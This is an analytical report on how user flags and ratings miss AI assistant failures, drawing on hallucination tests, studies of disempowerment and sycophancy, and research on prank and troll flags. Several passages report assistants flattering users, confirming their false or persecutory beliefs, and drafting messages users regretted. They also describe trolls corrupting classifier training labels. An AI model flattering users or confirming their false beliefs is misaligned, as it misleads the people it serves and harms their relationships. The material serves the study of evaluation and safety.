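### What the test does well

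Flagged conversations come from real use and include the vague questions and long histories that writers of artificial tests tend to leave out. They are also difficult, because they contain questions that at least one model has already got wrong. This makes them useful for comparing models, which a test can't do if every model scores nearly full marks. Users also cared enough to report these errors, which suggests that many of them mattered to someone.

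User flags determine which conversations enter the test. The grader then examines the whole of each new answer, so it can also find false claims that an ordinary reader would accept.

The August results are some evidence that improvements on flagged conversations extend to others. GPT-5.6 Sol's error rates fell by roughly 60% on all three sets of prompts. Luna's fell by roughly 30% both on the flagged conversations and on the set representing fact-heavy ChatGPT use, which OpenAI did not select by flags. If the flagged conversations were unusual, results on these two sets might have differed. But OpenAI describes all three sets as prompts on which models are especially likely to hallucinate, so the results are weaker evidence of improvement on everyday questions.

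*GPT 5.5*, thezvi's commentary on the GPT-5.5 card, objects that testing on an older model's known failures should in theory give any new model a small edge. The reasoning is sound. If two models answer the same 1,000 questions and each gets 50 wrong, with 30 of those errors in common, the newer model fails only 30 of the 50 questions that the older one failed. It looks 40% better on those questions, although the two are equally accurate overall. Having the older model answer the questions again would shrink this edge, because some of its errors were due to chance. If the flagged answers came from models other than the older one being compared, the edge may disappear. OpenAI states only that the flags came from users of "our prior models".

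If testing on flagged conversations gave new models a large advantage, they would probably improve more on those conversations than on other difficult questions. In the four cases where OpenAI gave figures for both, they improved on flagged conversations by about the same amount or less. High-stakes questions may be easier to improve on, but these results give no sign that flagged conversations greatly overstate new models' improvement.

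### Errors that never enter the test

A more serious problem is that the test includes only conversations in which a user noticed something wrong. In the earlier example, users flagged 18 of the assistant's 400 obvious failures and 12 of its 1,600 subtle ones. The company might use these 30 cases to choose between two new models. Model A fixes 90% of the obvious failures and none of the subtle ones, while Model B does the reverse.

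| | Flagged failures that remain | Fall in flagged failures | All failures that remain | Fall in all failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | About 14 of 30 | 54% | 1,640 of 2,000 | 18% |
| Model B | About 19 of 30 | 36% | 560 of 2,000 | 72% |

The company would choose Model A, although Model B leaves users with about a third as many failures.

Like OpenAI's measure of repeated errors, this illustration counts only whether the flagged failure comes back. Checking the answer for any error would catch some mistakes that users miss, since the grader can find subtle mistakes in a conversation that a user flagged for an obvious one. But the grader can't find mistakes on topics where users never notice anything wrong. A person who asks about an unfamiliar tax rule may get a false answer and follow it without flagging it, so the conversation never enters the test.

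The July version of GPT-5.6 Sol repeated flagged errors significantly less often than GPT-5.5 but made only slightly fewer errors overall. For users, the main change may have been which errors they encountered. A company that published only the drop in repeated flagged errors would have exaggerated the improvement.

One possible reason for this pattern is that the new model had learned from the flagged conversations. OpenAI lists information that users provide among its training data, and does not mention in its account of the test whether it kept the flagged conversations out of training. If it included some, the model might correct those errors without becoming more accurate on new questions.

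Users can also flag correct answers as errors. If someone flags a correct date because they misremember it, a new model that gives the same date will appear to repeat a hallucination unless the grader first checks the complaint. OpenAI describes using web access to check the new answers, but does not describe checking the users' complaints.

The grader can compare a claim about a famous battle with many web pages, but it may find nothing about a small company's refund policy. OpenAI doesn't report in its accounts of the test how often the grader agrees with human experts. The grader could misjudge some claims and still rank two models correctly, as long as it made the same kinds of mistake about both. The ranking would be less reliable if one model tended to make errors that the grader misses.

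Removing personal details can cause further mistakes. In a separate test on representative ChatGPT conversations, OpenAI found signs that GPT-5.5 fabricated facts more often than GPT-5.4. It suspected that some of the apparent fabrications were false alarms caused by removing personal details, and that this problem might affect the two models differently. The user-flagged conversations have also had personal details removed, so similar false alarms could occur there. For example, a true statement about a named person may look false once the name is missing.

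If the increase was real, GPT-5.5 improved on flagged conversations while getting worse in one respect on ordinary ones. The comparison is imperfect because the second test looked for deceptive behaviour, and a model can state a falsehood without any sign of deception. Still, the comparison is a reason not to treat a good result on flagged conversations as proof that a model is more truthful everywhere.

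OpenAI warns against using the test to estimate how often ChatGPT is wrong. It chose these conversations for their difficulty, so it expects error rates on them to be much higher than in ordinary use. A steep fall in errors on flagged conversations also doesn't show that users now catch most of the errors that remain.

### Checking answers that nobody flagged

The most direct remedy is to have experts check a random sample of answers, including those that nobody flagged. OpenAI already samples ordinary traffic to predict other problems in new models, such as disallowed content and deceptive behaviour. It picks random ChatGPT conversations, has the new model write the final answer again and uses software to label the result. An audit of factual accuracy could use the same method, with specialists instead of software labelling the answers.

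Such a sample also has gaps. OpenAI includes only users who allow it to use their data to improve its models, and leaves out conversations that involve more than text. When it used the method to reproduce GPT-5.5's known rates of deceptive behaviour, the estimates were typically too high or too low by a factor of 1.5. A company measuring its current model's accuracy can avoid that error by checking the original answers instead of generating new ones.

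The reviewers should know the subject, have time to consult reliable sources and not know which answers users flagged. A general reviewer who reads quickly may miss the same convincing mistakes the user missed, as the evaluators in the experiment by Wen and colleagues often did. Checking each claim separately makes reviewers less likely to overlook a false detail in an answer that seems good overall. A simple random sample may contain few questions on law or medicine, so the company can draw extra answers on such topics, provided it corrects for this when estimating the overall failure rate.

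Checking sources takes less work and can cover many more answers. Software can test whether each cited page exists, and a person or a model can then check whether it supports the claim. An answer is especially likely to deceive users when it cites a real page for something the page does not contain, because the link looks like evidence. This check will miss errors in the sources, and claims without a source need a different check. Showing users the sources may also help them catch errors, as the 2025 experiment by Kim and colleagues suggests, but only if users read the sources.

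Users discover some errors only after acting on an answer. To find these, a company could ask a random group of users a week or a month later whether they had used a particular answer and how it turned out. The group should include people who flagged nothing and people who pressed the thumbs-up. Many won't reply, and those who had a bad experience may be more likely to reply than others, so the replies alone would not give an error rate. They could still reveal failures that no one could have recognised during the conversation, such as a repair that broke again or a form that an office rejected.

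Combining the follow-up with an expert audit would show why users don't flag errors. Suppose experts find 100 false answers, of which users flagged two. Before sharing the experts' findings, the company asks all 100 users whether they noticed anything wrong. If everyone replies and 15 had noticed the error, including the two who flagged it, a better form could add at most 13 flags. The other 85 users would need a more candid answer or a way to check it, and the company should tell them that the answer they received was wrong.

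## Harmful answers that users rate highly

Some failures please users for the same reason that they do harm. For example, someone who suspects a partner of being manipulative may ask an assistant for its opinion, and the assistant, having heard only one side, may reply that the partner clearly is. The user understands this answer and is glad to have it, so even a well-designed report form is unlikely to prompt the user to flag the answer, and the user may press the thumbs-up. By contrast, a user who receives a wrong treaty date would probably object if someone pointed out the mistake.

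A user can also like an answer and miss its fault, as when the assistant confirms a false belief. Such answers are harder to correct than a wrong date. A link to a reliable source may be enough to show a user that a date is wrong, but a user who wants a belief confirmed has a reason to ignore the link.

### Distorted beliefs, judgments and actions

The main evidence from real use comes from *Who's in Charge?*, the January 2026 analysis of Claude conversations by researchers at Anthropic, the ACS Research Group and the University of Toronto. The paper uses "disempowerment" for three ways a conversation can lead someone astray.

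| What the conversation distorts | What creates the potential for harm | Signs that the harm has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | The assistant confirms a doubtful belief or makes up information | The user adopts a false belief, and may act on it |
| Value judgments | The user hands moral questions to the assistant, such as "Am I a good person?" | The user regrets or resents having followed the assistant's judgment |
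| Actions | The assistant makes a personal decision for the user, or writes the words for it | The user acts on the advice and regrets it |

The paper gives the example of someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant could falsely convince this person that the forest is worthless scrubland. It could press them to put economic growth above nature when those aren't their real priorities. Or it could draft a public comment that misstates their position.

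A conversation can have potential for disempowerment without being a failure. A patient depends on a doctor both for medicine and for an understanding of the illness, which creates that potential, but a good doctor uses the position in the patient's interest. Transcripts rarely show what users value or what they did next, so the researchers mainly measured potential. They counted harm as actualised only if the conversation contained signs of it, such as the remark "I should have listened to my own intuition".

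Severe cases are rare. The researchers used Claude Opus 4.5 to classify conversations from a sample of 1.5 million from one week of December 2025, and found severe potential for distorted beliefs in about 1 in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any kind was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%. Claude created the potential for distorted beliefs more often through sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or their interests) than by inventing facts, which it seldom did.

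### How users rated these conversations

The researchers then classified 563,612 interactions that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025, with nearly 43,000 from each full month. Users gave a thumbs-up to 79.8% of them. The share was higher among interactions with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, whether it concerned users' beliefs, value judgments or actions.

A company that looks for such conversations among its thumbs-downs will therefore find a smaller proportion of them than if it read rated conversations at random. Suppose 500 of 10,000 rated conversations (5%) have the potential, and users give 85% of those a thumbs-up and the other 75 a thumbs-down. If users give 2,020 thumbs-downs in all, 3.7% of the downvoted conversations have the potential. A thumbs-down makes the problem slightly less likely in this case, whereas a flag made an ordinary failure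 19 times as likely in the worked example near the beginning.

Once there were signs that harm had occurred, ratings differed by the type of harm. Users who had adopted false beliefs still gave more thumbs-ups than the baseline. Some had cancelled subscriptions or ended relationships because of those beliefs, and most kept believing them. Ratings were well below the baseline when the harm was to users' value judgments or actions. Some of these users had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude wrote, then told Claude "it wasn't me" or "I regretted it instantly".

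This contrast partly follows from how the researchers recognised each harm. A common sign of a distorted action was regret, so these users were predictably unhappy. Signs of an adopted belief included remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", which come from satisfied people. Someone who sent a message, lost a friend and never reopened the chat would not appear in either group. The result for value judgments probably rests on few cases, because the researchers found no actualised harm of that kind in the December sample.

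The ratings still suggest that flags can reveal harmful answers only when users suffer a consequence, connect it with the answer and return to report it. If an answer leads a user to send a badly judged text message, all of this can happen within an hour. It may not happen when an answer encourages a false belief, because the user can interpret later events as support for that belief. In some conversations, users treated technical glitches and encounters at work as proof that people were persecuting them, and Claude agreed. Allan Brooks complained to OpenAI only after he had stopped believing what ChatGPT told him.

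### What the ratings leave open

Users in the study rated whole conversations, so a high rating may reflect one useful answer in an otherwise harmful exchange. The researchers also couldn't know how the same users would have rated more cautious replies, so they can't show that users preferred the harmful part. People who want relationship advice might rate more generously than people whose code won't run, although the researchers found the same pattern across topics.

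The classifier makes mistakes too. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's on a scale of none, mild, moderate and severe, but the comparison depends on separating mild cases from moderate ones, which are only one level apart. Claude also writes summaries of groups of similar conversations, and Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that such summaries sometimes "assume the worst" and overstate safety problems. This casts more doubt on the study's vivid descriptions than on its counts, since the classifier could always choose "none".

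Timing may explain some of the higher ratings. The overall thumbs-up rate rose from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.7% a year later, and conversations with potential for disempowerment also became more common, so more of them came from months when ratings were higher overall. The researchers describe no adjustment for this, but the effect would be small. Even if all these conversations dated from April 2025 or later, and users had rated them like any others, their thumbs-up rate would have been about 82.5%, less than three points above the baseline.

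### Why a rise in the rated sample may not be a rise everywhere

The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment grew over the period, rising sharply around June 2025. Anthropic had recently released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but the rise continued over several months, so the new models are unlikely to explain all of it. The share of rated conversations with signs that users had adopted false beliefs reached about 1% by August 2025, then fell somewhat.

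The share of conversations with potential for disempowerment could grow in this sample even if they were no more common in Claude's traffic as a whole. As models improve, users have fewer basic failures to complain about, so other conversations make up more of what they rate. Thumbs-downs fell from 27.2% of the sample in December 2024 to 16.3% in October 2025. Suppose users rated 10,000 conversations in December 2024, including 300 with potential for disempowerment. If the number of thumbs-ups stayed at 7,280 and only thumbs-downs fell, the total in October would be about 8,700, and the same 300 conversations would make up 3.4% of it instead of 3%. The researchers drew about the same number of conversations from each full month, so their sample would not show a drop in the number of conversations users rated.

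Users also rated more conversations about personal matters and fewer about software. This shift can't explain the whole rise, because the potential for disempowerment also became more common within the personal topics. People may have grown more comfortable telling Claude about their troubles, or more people in distress may have begun to rate its answers. Anthropic reports that sycophantic behaviour has declined across generations of Claude, so an increase in flattery is a less likely cause.

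The researchers also looked for signs that disempowerment attracts users. In months when mental health and psychology made up a larger share of the rated conversations, a larger share of the conversations on that topic had potential for disempowerment. The correlation was 0.92, where 1 is a perfect positive association. This is weak evidence, because two things that both increase over 14 months will correlate even if neither affects the other.

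The researchers could not check the trend against random samples of all traffic from earlier months, because Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for a shorter time than rated ones. Their December sample could serve as a baseline for later comparisons.

### Experiments with flattering answers

Researchers can assign similar people different answers and compare their ratings. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute from a Reddit forum whose readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that sided with either the poster or the forum's readers. In the third, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o that either approved or disapproved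 of their behaviour.

Participants rated the approving replies about 9% to 15% higher in quality. They also trusted the approving AI more and were more willing to use it again. After the live conversations, people who had received approval rated themselves about one point higher on a seven-point scale of how right they were. They were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

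Written comments might not have exposed the problem. In the 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, participants described the approving AI as objective or fair about as often as the disapproving one. A company reading such comments could conclude that its assistant gave balanced advice.

But the comparison favoured the flattering AI. In the preprint, the other version had instructions to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so participants may have disliked the condemnation more than they liked the flattery. In the third experiment, nobody had established who was at fault, so some people may have rated the disapproving AI poorly because it was wrong about them. Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral version, and they note that people often took neutral replies as approval.

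In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. They told one to put accuracy first, one to flatter mildly and one to flatter strongly, and gave the fourth no special instructions so that it could serve as an ordinary assistant for comparison. Each of the 200 participants used one version to discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard. In a separate automated test, the researchers repeatedly challenged each version's answers to factual questions.

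| Version | Correct answers after repeated challenges | Respect rating compared with accuracy-first | Satisfaction rating compared with accuracy-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 81.9% | – | – |
| Ordinary | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Mildly flattering | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Strongly flattering | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

The ratings are on five-point scales and adjusted for differences between the groups. People liked the accuracy-first version least, but they didn't rate the version with extra flattery significantly higher than the ordinary assistant. One reason may be that the ordinary assistant was already agreeable. It matched the user's stated view 72% to 80% of the time in tests where neutral answers would match it half the time.

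The results for the ordinary and strongly flattering versions are more worrying for a company that compares versions by user ratings. Participants were about equally satisfied with both, although one gave up correct answers far more readily than the other. They had little chance to notice this, because they discussed opinions with the assistant and took no part in the factual test. Naveed and Fain point out that their instructions changed the assistant's tone as well as how much it agreed. An assistant that disagreed more warmly might be just as accurate without losing approval.

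Many people prefer a flattering assistant even after trying alternatives. In an experiment from *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic AI, a neutral one and a challenging one. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the sycophantic AI, compared with about a third expected by chance. Those who chose it were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than other participants to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. A company can't tell from a thumbs-up whether the user is rewarding useful advice or the feeling of being understood.

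Flattery can also mislead without any false statements. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), participants tried to work out a hidden rule about numbers. Of those who received random examples that fitted the rule, 29.5% discovered it, nearly five times the share among those who received examples from a GPT model with its default behaviour. If the rule is "even numbers" and a user guesses "multiples of four", an assistant that offers 8, 12 and 16 gives correct examples that each make the user more confident in the wrong guess. The user has no error to flag and may be grateful for the help.

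### When users want the assistant to decide

A high rating may also mean that the user sensibly chose to let the assistant decide. *Who's in Charge?* accepts that deference is not harmful in itself, and suggests that the ratings it studied could reflect a "robust human desire to defer". Many users asked Claude directly to tell them what to do or to write something for them, so they had good reason to rate the answer highly when it did.

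The same researchers tested whether a preference model favours disempowering answers. Such models predict which answers people would prefer and can guide training, and Anthropic had trained this one to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. The researchers wrote 360 artificial conversations likely to provoke disempowering answers and generated 32 replies to each with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The preference model scored the replies, and Claude Opus 4.5 judged which were disempowering. The researchers then picked the highest-scoring reply from larger and larger groups, to imitate stronger training pressure. If the preference model had favoured disempowering replies, their share of the picked replies would have risen as the groups grew.

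The share of disempowering replies barely changed. The preference model therefore favoured disempowerment less than users' ratings suggested, but it did little to discourage it. A company that trained directly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings might have a worse problem, as OpenAI's withdrawal of an overly flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025 suggests. The test was limited because its conversations were artificial and Opus sometimes judged similar replies differently for no apparent reason.

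Some of the replies that Opus judged disempowering look like good service. In one conversation, a user has a report due, hasn't eaten by 1 pm and asks the assistant to "just decide for me". In one reply, the assistant tells the user to stop, eat something quick and then work for 45 minutes. In the other, it also recommends eating first but ends by asking, "What sounds more doable to you right now?" Both replies give sensible advice about a low-stakes decision. The preference model scored the direct reply 0.838 and the other −0.139. Opus judged only the direct reply disempowering, even though the user had asked the assistant to decide.

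The case for respecting a user's wish to delegate is weaker when the assistant distorts the facts. Someone who is hungry and lets an assistant choose their next task knows what they are delegating, but someone who asks whether the neighbours are spying on them and is told yes without evidence has not agreed to be misled. Personal messages fall in between, because some users freely asked Claude to write for them but regretted it once they saw the result.

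The delayed follow-up that can uncover factual errors would also help here. Some time after a user sends a message the assistant wrote, the company might correct any false claim the assistant had supported, then ask whether the user would send the message again. Approval at that point is much better evidence of a considered choice than a thumbs-up given on the day.

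## Prank, hostile and mistaken flags, especially from students

Users sometimes flag a good answer because they misread it, disliked it or wanted to make a joke. These false flags lower the share of flags that identify real failures, and a company that tries to filter them out will also discard some honest complaints. They are likely in schools, where a pupil might report a maths hint as violent to amuse the class.

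### Six causes of false flags

A reviewer can sometimes tell why someone sent a false flag from the pattern it leaves in the data.

| Cause | Example | Likely trace |
|---|---|---|
| Misclick | A phone user's thumb lands on the wrong icon | No comment; the user may undo the vote within seconds; more common on small screens |
| Misunderstanding | A learner insists that a wrong translation is right | A sincere, specific complaint that fails when someone checks it; other learners often make the same one |
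| Dislike of a correct answer | A pupil wants the solution and the tutor asks a question instead | Flags cluster on refusals, hints and unwelcome news; the user often repeats the request |
| Joke | A pupil reports a fractions exercise as sexual content | The most dramatic category on the form; a silly comment; several flags from one class within minutes |
| Grudge | A user who has lost access to a feature flags everything | Many flags from one account, whatever the answers contain; insults aimed at the company |
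| Coordinated campaign | Members of a forum flag every answer on a political subject | Many accounts, one topic, similar wording and a sudden start |

None of these patterns is conclusive, because honest reports can look much like a campaign. If an AI tutor gives thirty pupils the same wrong answer during a lesson, they may all flag it within minutes, from one school network and in similar words.

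Honest mistakes alone can make most flags false. Duolingo, a language-learning company, says it receives about 200,000 user reports a day on its exercises. In 72% of them, the learner argues that the app should have accepted an answer it marked wrong. Staff agree with only about 15% of the ones they review. The share of all such reports that are correct is probably lower, because staff start with those that software rates as most likely to be right. These reports are about marking, not a chatbot's answers, but students who use an assistant are also asking about things they haven't learned yet. Duolingo uses the mistaken reports to identify which points of grammar it should teach better.

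Flags that express dislike are harder to separate from real complaints. In the classroom AI tool Mindjoy, teachers can see which replies a pupil has marked thumbs-down. Morgan writes in *Giving feedback on tutor messages (thumbs up/thumbs down)* that sometimes the tutor was wrong and sometimes the pupil "just did not like being asked a question back". Education researchers say that pupils "game" tutoring software when, for example, they click through its hints until it gives the answer. A pupil who hopes to do the same with an AI tutor has a motive to flag every reply that withholds the answer. Khan Academy's help page *How do I leave feedback about Khanmigo?* asks pupils to do the opposite and press thumbs-down if the education nonprofit's AI tutor gives them the direct answer instead of helping them work it out.

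University students also seem to rate feedback partly by whether it got them unstuck. Niousha, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Evaluation Axis*, studied an AI tutor in a large programming course at the University of California, Berkeley. Students' ratings were more closely associated with whether they used the advice, and used it correctly, than with the quality of the teaching, both as judged by a language model. The rating scale had separate options for feedback that was "not helpful but made sense" and feedback that was misleading or wrong. An assistant's report form could do the same, so that students can express annoyance without alleging an error.

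The clearest descriptions of hostile reporters come from social media. For three weeks in November 2014, the nonprofit Women, Action, and the Media collected reports of harassment on Twitter and passed the serious ones to the company. *Reporting, Reviewing, and Responding to Harassment on Twitter* (Matias, Johnson et al., 2015) describes three kinds of people who misused the reporting form. False flaggers accused an account of harassment to silence or intimidate its owner, and sometimes gave inaccurate contact details. Report trolls pretended to be victims. Their stories tended to be stereotyped and contain wordplay, but some trolls gave working contact details to keep the performance going. Spewers used the form to insult and threaten the reviewers.

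Reviewers judged only 317 of the 811 reports genuine. The group also declined reports that showed no sign of gendered harassment, its main concern, so the rest were not all malicious. Someone who flags an AI answer can't silence another account holder by doing so, but might still hope to make the company restrict a topic.

*Collective Obfuscation and Crowdsourcing* (2022) describes a milder kind of dishonesty, in which people with real complaints exaggerate their urgency to get priority. A user of an assistant might likewise choose "harmful" for an answer that is merely wrong. The flag would count towards overall precision because the failure is real, but it would be a false flag in the "harmful" category.

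On some sites, most reporters seem to behave well. *The Social World of Content Abusers in Community Question Answering* (2015) covers Yahoo Answers, where users could report as many posts as they liked. Users who sent more reports also tended to send more valid ones, with correlations of 0.80 for questions and 0.92 for answers. The paper takes this as a sign that users in general did not exploit the system. But a correlation can't show what share of reports were valid, because it would be perfect even if exactly one in ten of every user's reports were valid.

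### How often students flag as a joke

There appears to be no published count of joke flags in classroom AI tools. The closest measurement comes from a compulsory university English course, where students received AI comments on their essay drafts and could like or dislike each one. In *How Well Does AI-Generated Feedback Work?*, Coyne, Galvan-Sosa and colleagues (2026) break down 588 of these ratings, of which 45 were dislikes. Students gave written reasons for 22 of the dislikes. All of the reasons concerned the accuracy of the comment or the words it highlighted, and none was a joke.

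The other 23 dislikes came without a reason. Even if all of them were pranks, they would make up only about 1 in 850 of the 19,470 comments students viewed. This low rate may not apply to 13-year-olds, who have less reason to take a form seriously than undergraduates do in a course they must pass. Experienced teachers also rated a sample of the comments, and their ratings had no significant link to students' likes and dislikes. But with so few dislikes, the comparison could easily have missed a real link.

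Some teenagers give joke answers in surveys. Robinson-Cimpian calls young people who give extreme and possibly untruthful answers to several questions "mischievous responders" in *Inaccurate Estimation of Disparities Due to Mischievous Responders* (2014). He and a colleague had earlier tried to spot them by picking out survey answers that teenagers would probably find funny but that should have little to do with being gay, according to MPR News' *'Mischievous responders' confound research on teens* (2014). If the teenagers who say they are gay also give an implausible number of the funny answers, some of them are probably joking about both.

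These jokes can distort results about small groups. Suppose 100 of 10,000 pupils belong to a minority and another 50 falsely claim to. The jokers make up a third of the apparent minority, but they would be only about 0.5% of the majority if counted there. In a later analysis of national data, the same researcher found that mischievous responders had significantly affected estimates of health differences between gay, bisexual and questioning teenagers and their peers (reported by Medical Xpress, 2018).

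A similar test could help identify prank flags. A pupil who reports one hint as violent, the next as sexual and a third as illegal is probably joking, especially if a reviewer finds nothing wrong with any of them. But surveys can show only that some teenagers joke on forms, not how many would bother to send prank flags about a chatbot without being asked to flag anything.

Students rarely seem to abuse a reporting system they know to be serious. Safe2Tell lets children and adults in Colorado anonymously report threats to students' safety. Safe2Tell's *Annual Report 2024-2025 School Year* (2026) covers 31,177 reports. Staff classed 2.2% as false, meaning malicious, and 1.2% as unintended misuse. There were 115 prank calls. The share of false reports had been 3.7% a year earlier, according to The Gazette (2024).

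The remaining 96.6% were "valid" only in the sense that the sender acted in good faith. Of 2,568 valid reports about school staff, investigators marked 620 as unfounded. Safe2Tell's figures are therefore better evidence of how often senders are honest than of how often they are right. They may also be a poor guide to pranks on an AI tool. A false report to Safe2Tell can bring the police to a classmate's home, which deters some jokers and attracts some bullies, but a thumbs-down on a chatbot has no such consequence.

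*MinorBench* (2025), a study of AI risks to children, examined more than 26,000 prompts from classroom chatbots and found that some pupils swore at the chatbot and tried out racist slurs on it. Those pupils might also misuse a report button for fun, but the study did not count flags.

### When the software flags the pupil

In schools, "flag" often means an automated mark on something a pupil wrote, which may be unrelated to the quality of the AI's answer.

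Pupils can press thumbs-down to complain about Khan Academy's tutor, Khanmigo. Separately, moderation software scans their conversations for profanity, threats, sexual content, bullying and references to self-harm. Khan Academy's *Why did Khanmigo flag my conversation?* says that this includes threats "even if meant as a joke", and that the software sometimes flags appropriate messages. When it flags a conversation, an email goes to a parent, to the teacher who set the assignment or to the pupil's main teachers, depending on the account, according to *What happens if my child or student's Khanmigo conversation gets flagged?* A pupil who breaks the rules can lose access, temporarily or permanently, and can appeal.

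An analyst who added the two kinds of flag together could blame the tutor for pupils' rudeness. The software might also wrongly flag a pupil who copies an offensive answer into the chat to ask why the tutor wrote it. Even a thumbs-down can feel risky if a teacher will see it. Mindjoy shows the number of replies a pupil has downvoted in an amber badge beside the pupil's name in the teacher's activity list. This probably discourages pranks, but it may also discourage shy pupils from reporting a real problem.

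*Safe Generative Chats in a WhatsApp Intelligent Tutoring System* (Levonian and Henkel, 2024) describes a trial of Rori, a WhatsApp maths tutor used mainly by pupils in West Africa and Rwanda. The trial added a short AI conversation about the value of practice. Between February and May 2024, 8,168 students sent 54,384 messages in these conversations, and the software flagged fewer than 8 in 10,000. The researchers read all 27 conversations with a flagged message and agreed that each flagged message deserved a correction. The only message marked as high risk contained violent language but no sign of self-harm, so it should have had a lower rating.

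The flags had high precision, but the software missed many conversations that needed a response. The researchers also read 48 conversations in which a message had come close to the threshold for a flag. In 40 of them, a student had written something that called for caution or a correction. The software had therefore flagged at most about 40% of the conversations that needed a response, although the tutor handled 37 of those 40 well without a flag.

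None of the AI's messages in the trial were objectionable, so the automated flags were not evidence of faults in its answers. Students' ratings weren't much more informative. In an earlier classroom test with 109 students, 16 conversations received fewer than five stars, and the researchers saw no clear difference between those and the five-star ones.

Other monitoring software flags far more. *Real-Time Data Shows Exactly How Students Use AI on School Technology* (Klein, 2026) reports that Securly, a company that sells internet filtering to schools, classed roughly one in five student interactions with AI as problematic. Securly counted cheating, while Rori's filter checked only for content such as harassment, sex and violence, so the gap doesn't show that one group of pupils behaved worse.

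### Why pranks do most damage in rare categories

Suppose that over a school term, pupils send 5 true reports of offensive answers from an AI tutor and 40 prank reports in the same category. Precision for that category is 5 out of 45, or 11%. If the pranksters had instead chosen "wrong answer", a category with 50 true reports, its precision would have been 50 out of 90, or 56%.

The same 40 jokes lower precision more in categories with few true reports. Serious failures such as threats or sexual content are usually rare, and their categories are also the most likely to attract jokes. Pranks may also continue as the tutor improves and true reports become rarer, which lowers precision further.

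A company that looks only at the precision of the whole form could miss a high rate of pranks in one category. If the 5 true reports and 40 pranks about offensive answers arrived alongside 500 true reports of wrong answers and 50 false ones, overall precision would be 85%. Ranking reports by their category's past precision would do even more harm, because reviewers would see reports of wrong answers first and reports of offensive ones last.

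Filtering out a true report also does more harm in a rare category. A filter that removes 36 of the 40 pranks and one of the 5 true reports raises precision to 50%, but the true report it removed may have been the only sign of a particular fault. If the same filter removed 10 of 50 reports of wrong answers, the other 40 would probably still reveal the most common mistakes.

Precision of 11% is too low for a company to act on reports automatically, but a person could check all 45 in less than an hour, at a minute each. For serious categories, reading every report will often be less work than building a good filter.

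### Separating helpful users from trolls

When there are too many reports to read, a company can use software to judge which users to trust. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, tested ways of doing this at Meta. Their models are small and old by today's standards, but the experiment shows how such filters work and where they fail.

The researchers trained a classifier to tell safe messages from unsafe ones, using 200 messages labelled by simulated users, each of whom supplied about ten. Helpers labelled every message correctly, while ordinary trolls gave the wrong label 80% of the time. In the main tests, half the users were trolls.

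To find bad labels, the researchers split the messages into groups. They trained a model on all the groups but one, then compared its predictions with users' labels in the group they had left out. They repeated this for each group. One filter removed every label that disagreed with the prediction. Another removed everything from users whose labels disagreed too often. A combined filter dropped the worst users, then removed suspicious labels from the rest.

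A softer method gave each label a score that combined how plausible it was with how plausible the same user's other labels were:

score = α × (plausibility of this label) + (1 − α) × (average plausibility of the user's other labels)

The weight α lies between 0 and 1. If α and the cut-off are both 0.5, a label with a plausibility of only 0.4 scores 0.65 and is kept when the user's other labels average 0.9, but scores 0.3 and is removed when they average 0.2. A generally reliable user can therefore contradict the model occasionally without losing the label.

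The table shows how often the final classifier was wrong on a separate set of correctly labelled messages.

| Filter | Helpers only | Half ordinary trolls | Half "gaslight" trolls |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 31% | 21% |
| Remove suspicious labels | 5% | 19% | 31% |
| Remove suspicious users | 6% | 23% | 38% |
| Remove both | 5% | 12% | 28% |
| Softer score | 4% | 15% | 30% |
| Perfect removal of false labels | 4% | 8% | 5% |

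The combined filter undid most of the damage from ordinary trolls, but only 54% of the labels it removed in that test were false. With no trolls, most filters made the classifier slightly worse because they could only discard good data.

All four filters backfired against "gaslight" trolls, who submitted only subtle unsafe messages and labelled them safe. Nobody else had labelled such messages correctly, so the filters had little to check the false labels against. The same weakness could hurt honest users, because someone who flags a harm that the model has never learned to recognise will, like a troll, disagree with its predictions.

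Ju and colleagues also tried two of the methods on conversations with BlenderBot 3, Meta's public chatbot. Paid reviewers judged 31% of users' messages to be of poor quality, and 42% of those to be rude or inappropriate. The software detected bad messages more accurately when it also used the user's other messages. The test covered users' messages and included no false flags. They also left open what happens when users can like an answer, flag it or do nothing, as they can in most assistants. The simulation is a poor guide to how much damage real pranks do, because half its users acted in bad faith and each gave only ten labels.

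Research shows that people can corrupt a model with their votes, so false flags matter more to a company that trains on them than to one that only reads them.

### How filters silence honest users

Companies have also used reliability scores on real reports. In August 2018, Morris reported in *Facebook Is Rating How Trustworthy You Are* that Facebook had begun to score users' trustworthiness from zero to one. Tessa Lyons, who managed the company's work on misinformation, told The Washington Post that people often reported stories as false because they disagreed with them or wanted to hurt a publisher. Boing Boing quoted her as explaining that Facebook might therefore give more weight to someone whose earlier report a fact-checker had confirmed than to someone who reported articles indiscriminately. According to *Facebook is rating the trustworthiness of its users to fight fake news*, South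 China Morning Post's reprint of the Washington Post story, the score was one signal among thousands, and a user did not have a single score for all purposes. Columbia Journalism Review objected that Facebook kept the criteria secret. Secrecy makes a score harder to cheat, but it also prevents users from challenging an unfairly low score.

A simple version of such a score is

reliability = (confirmed reports + 1) / (checked reports + 2)

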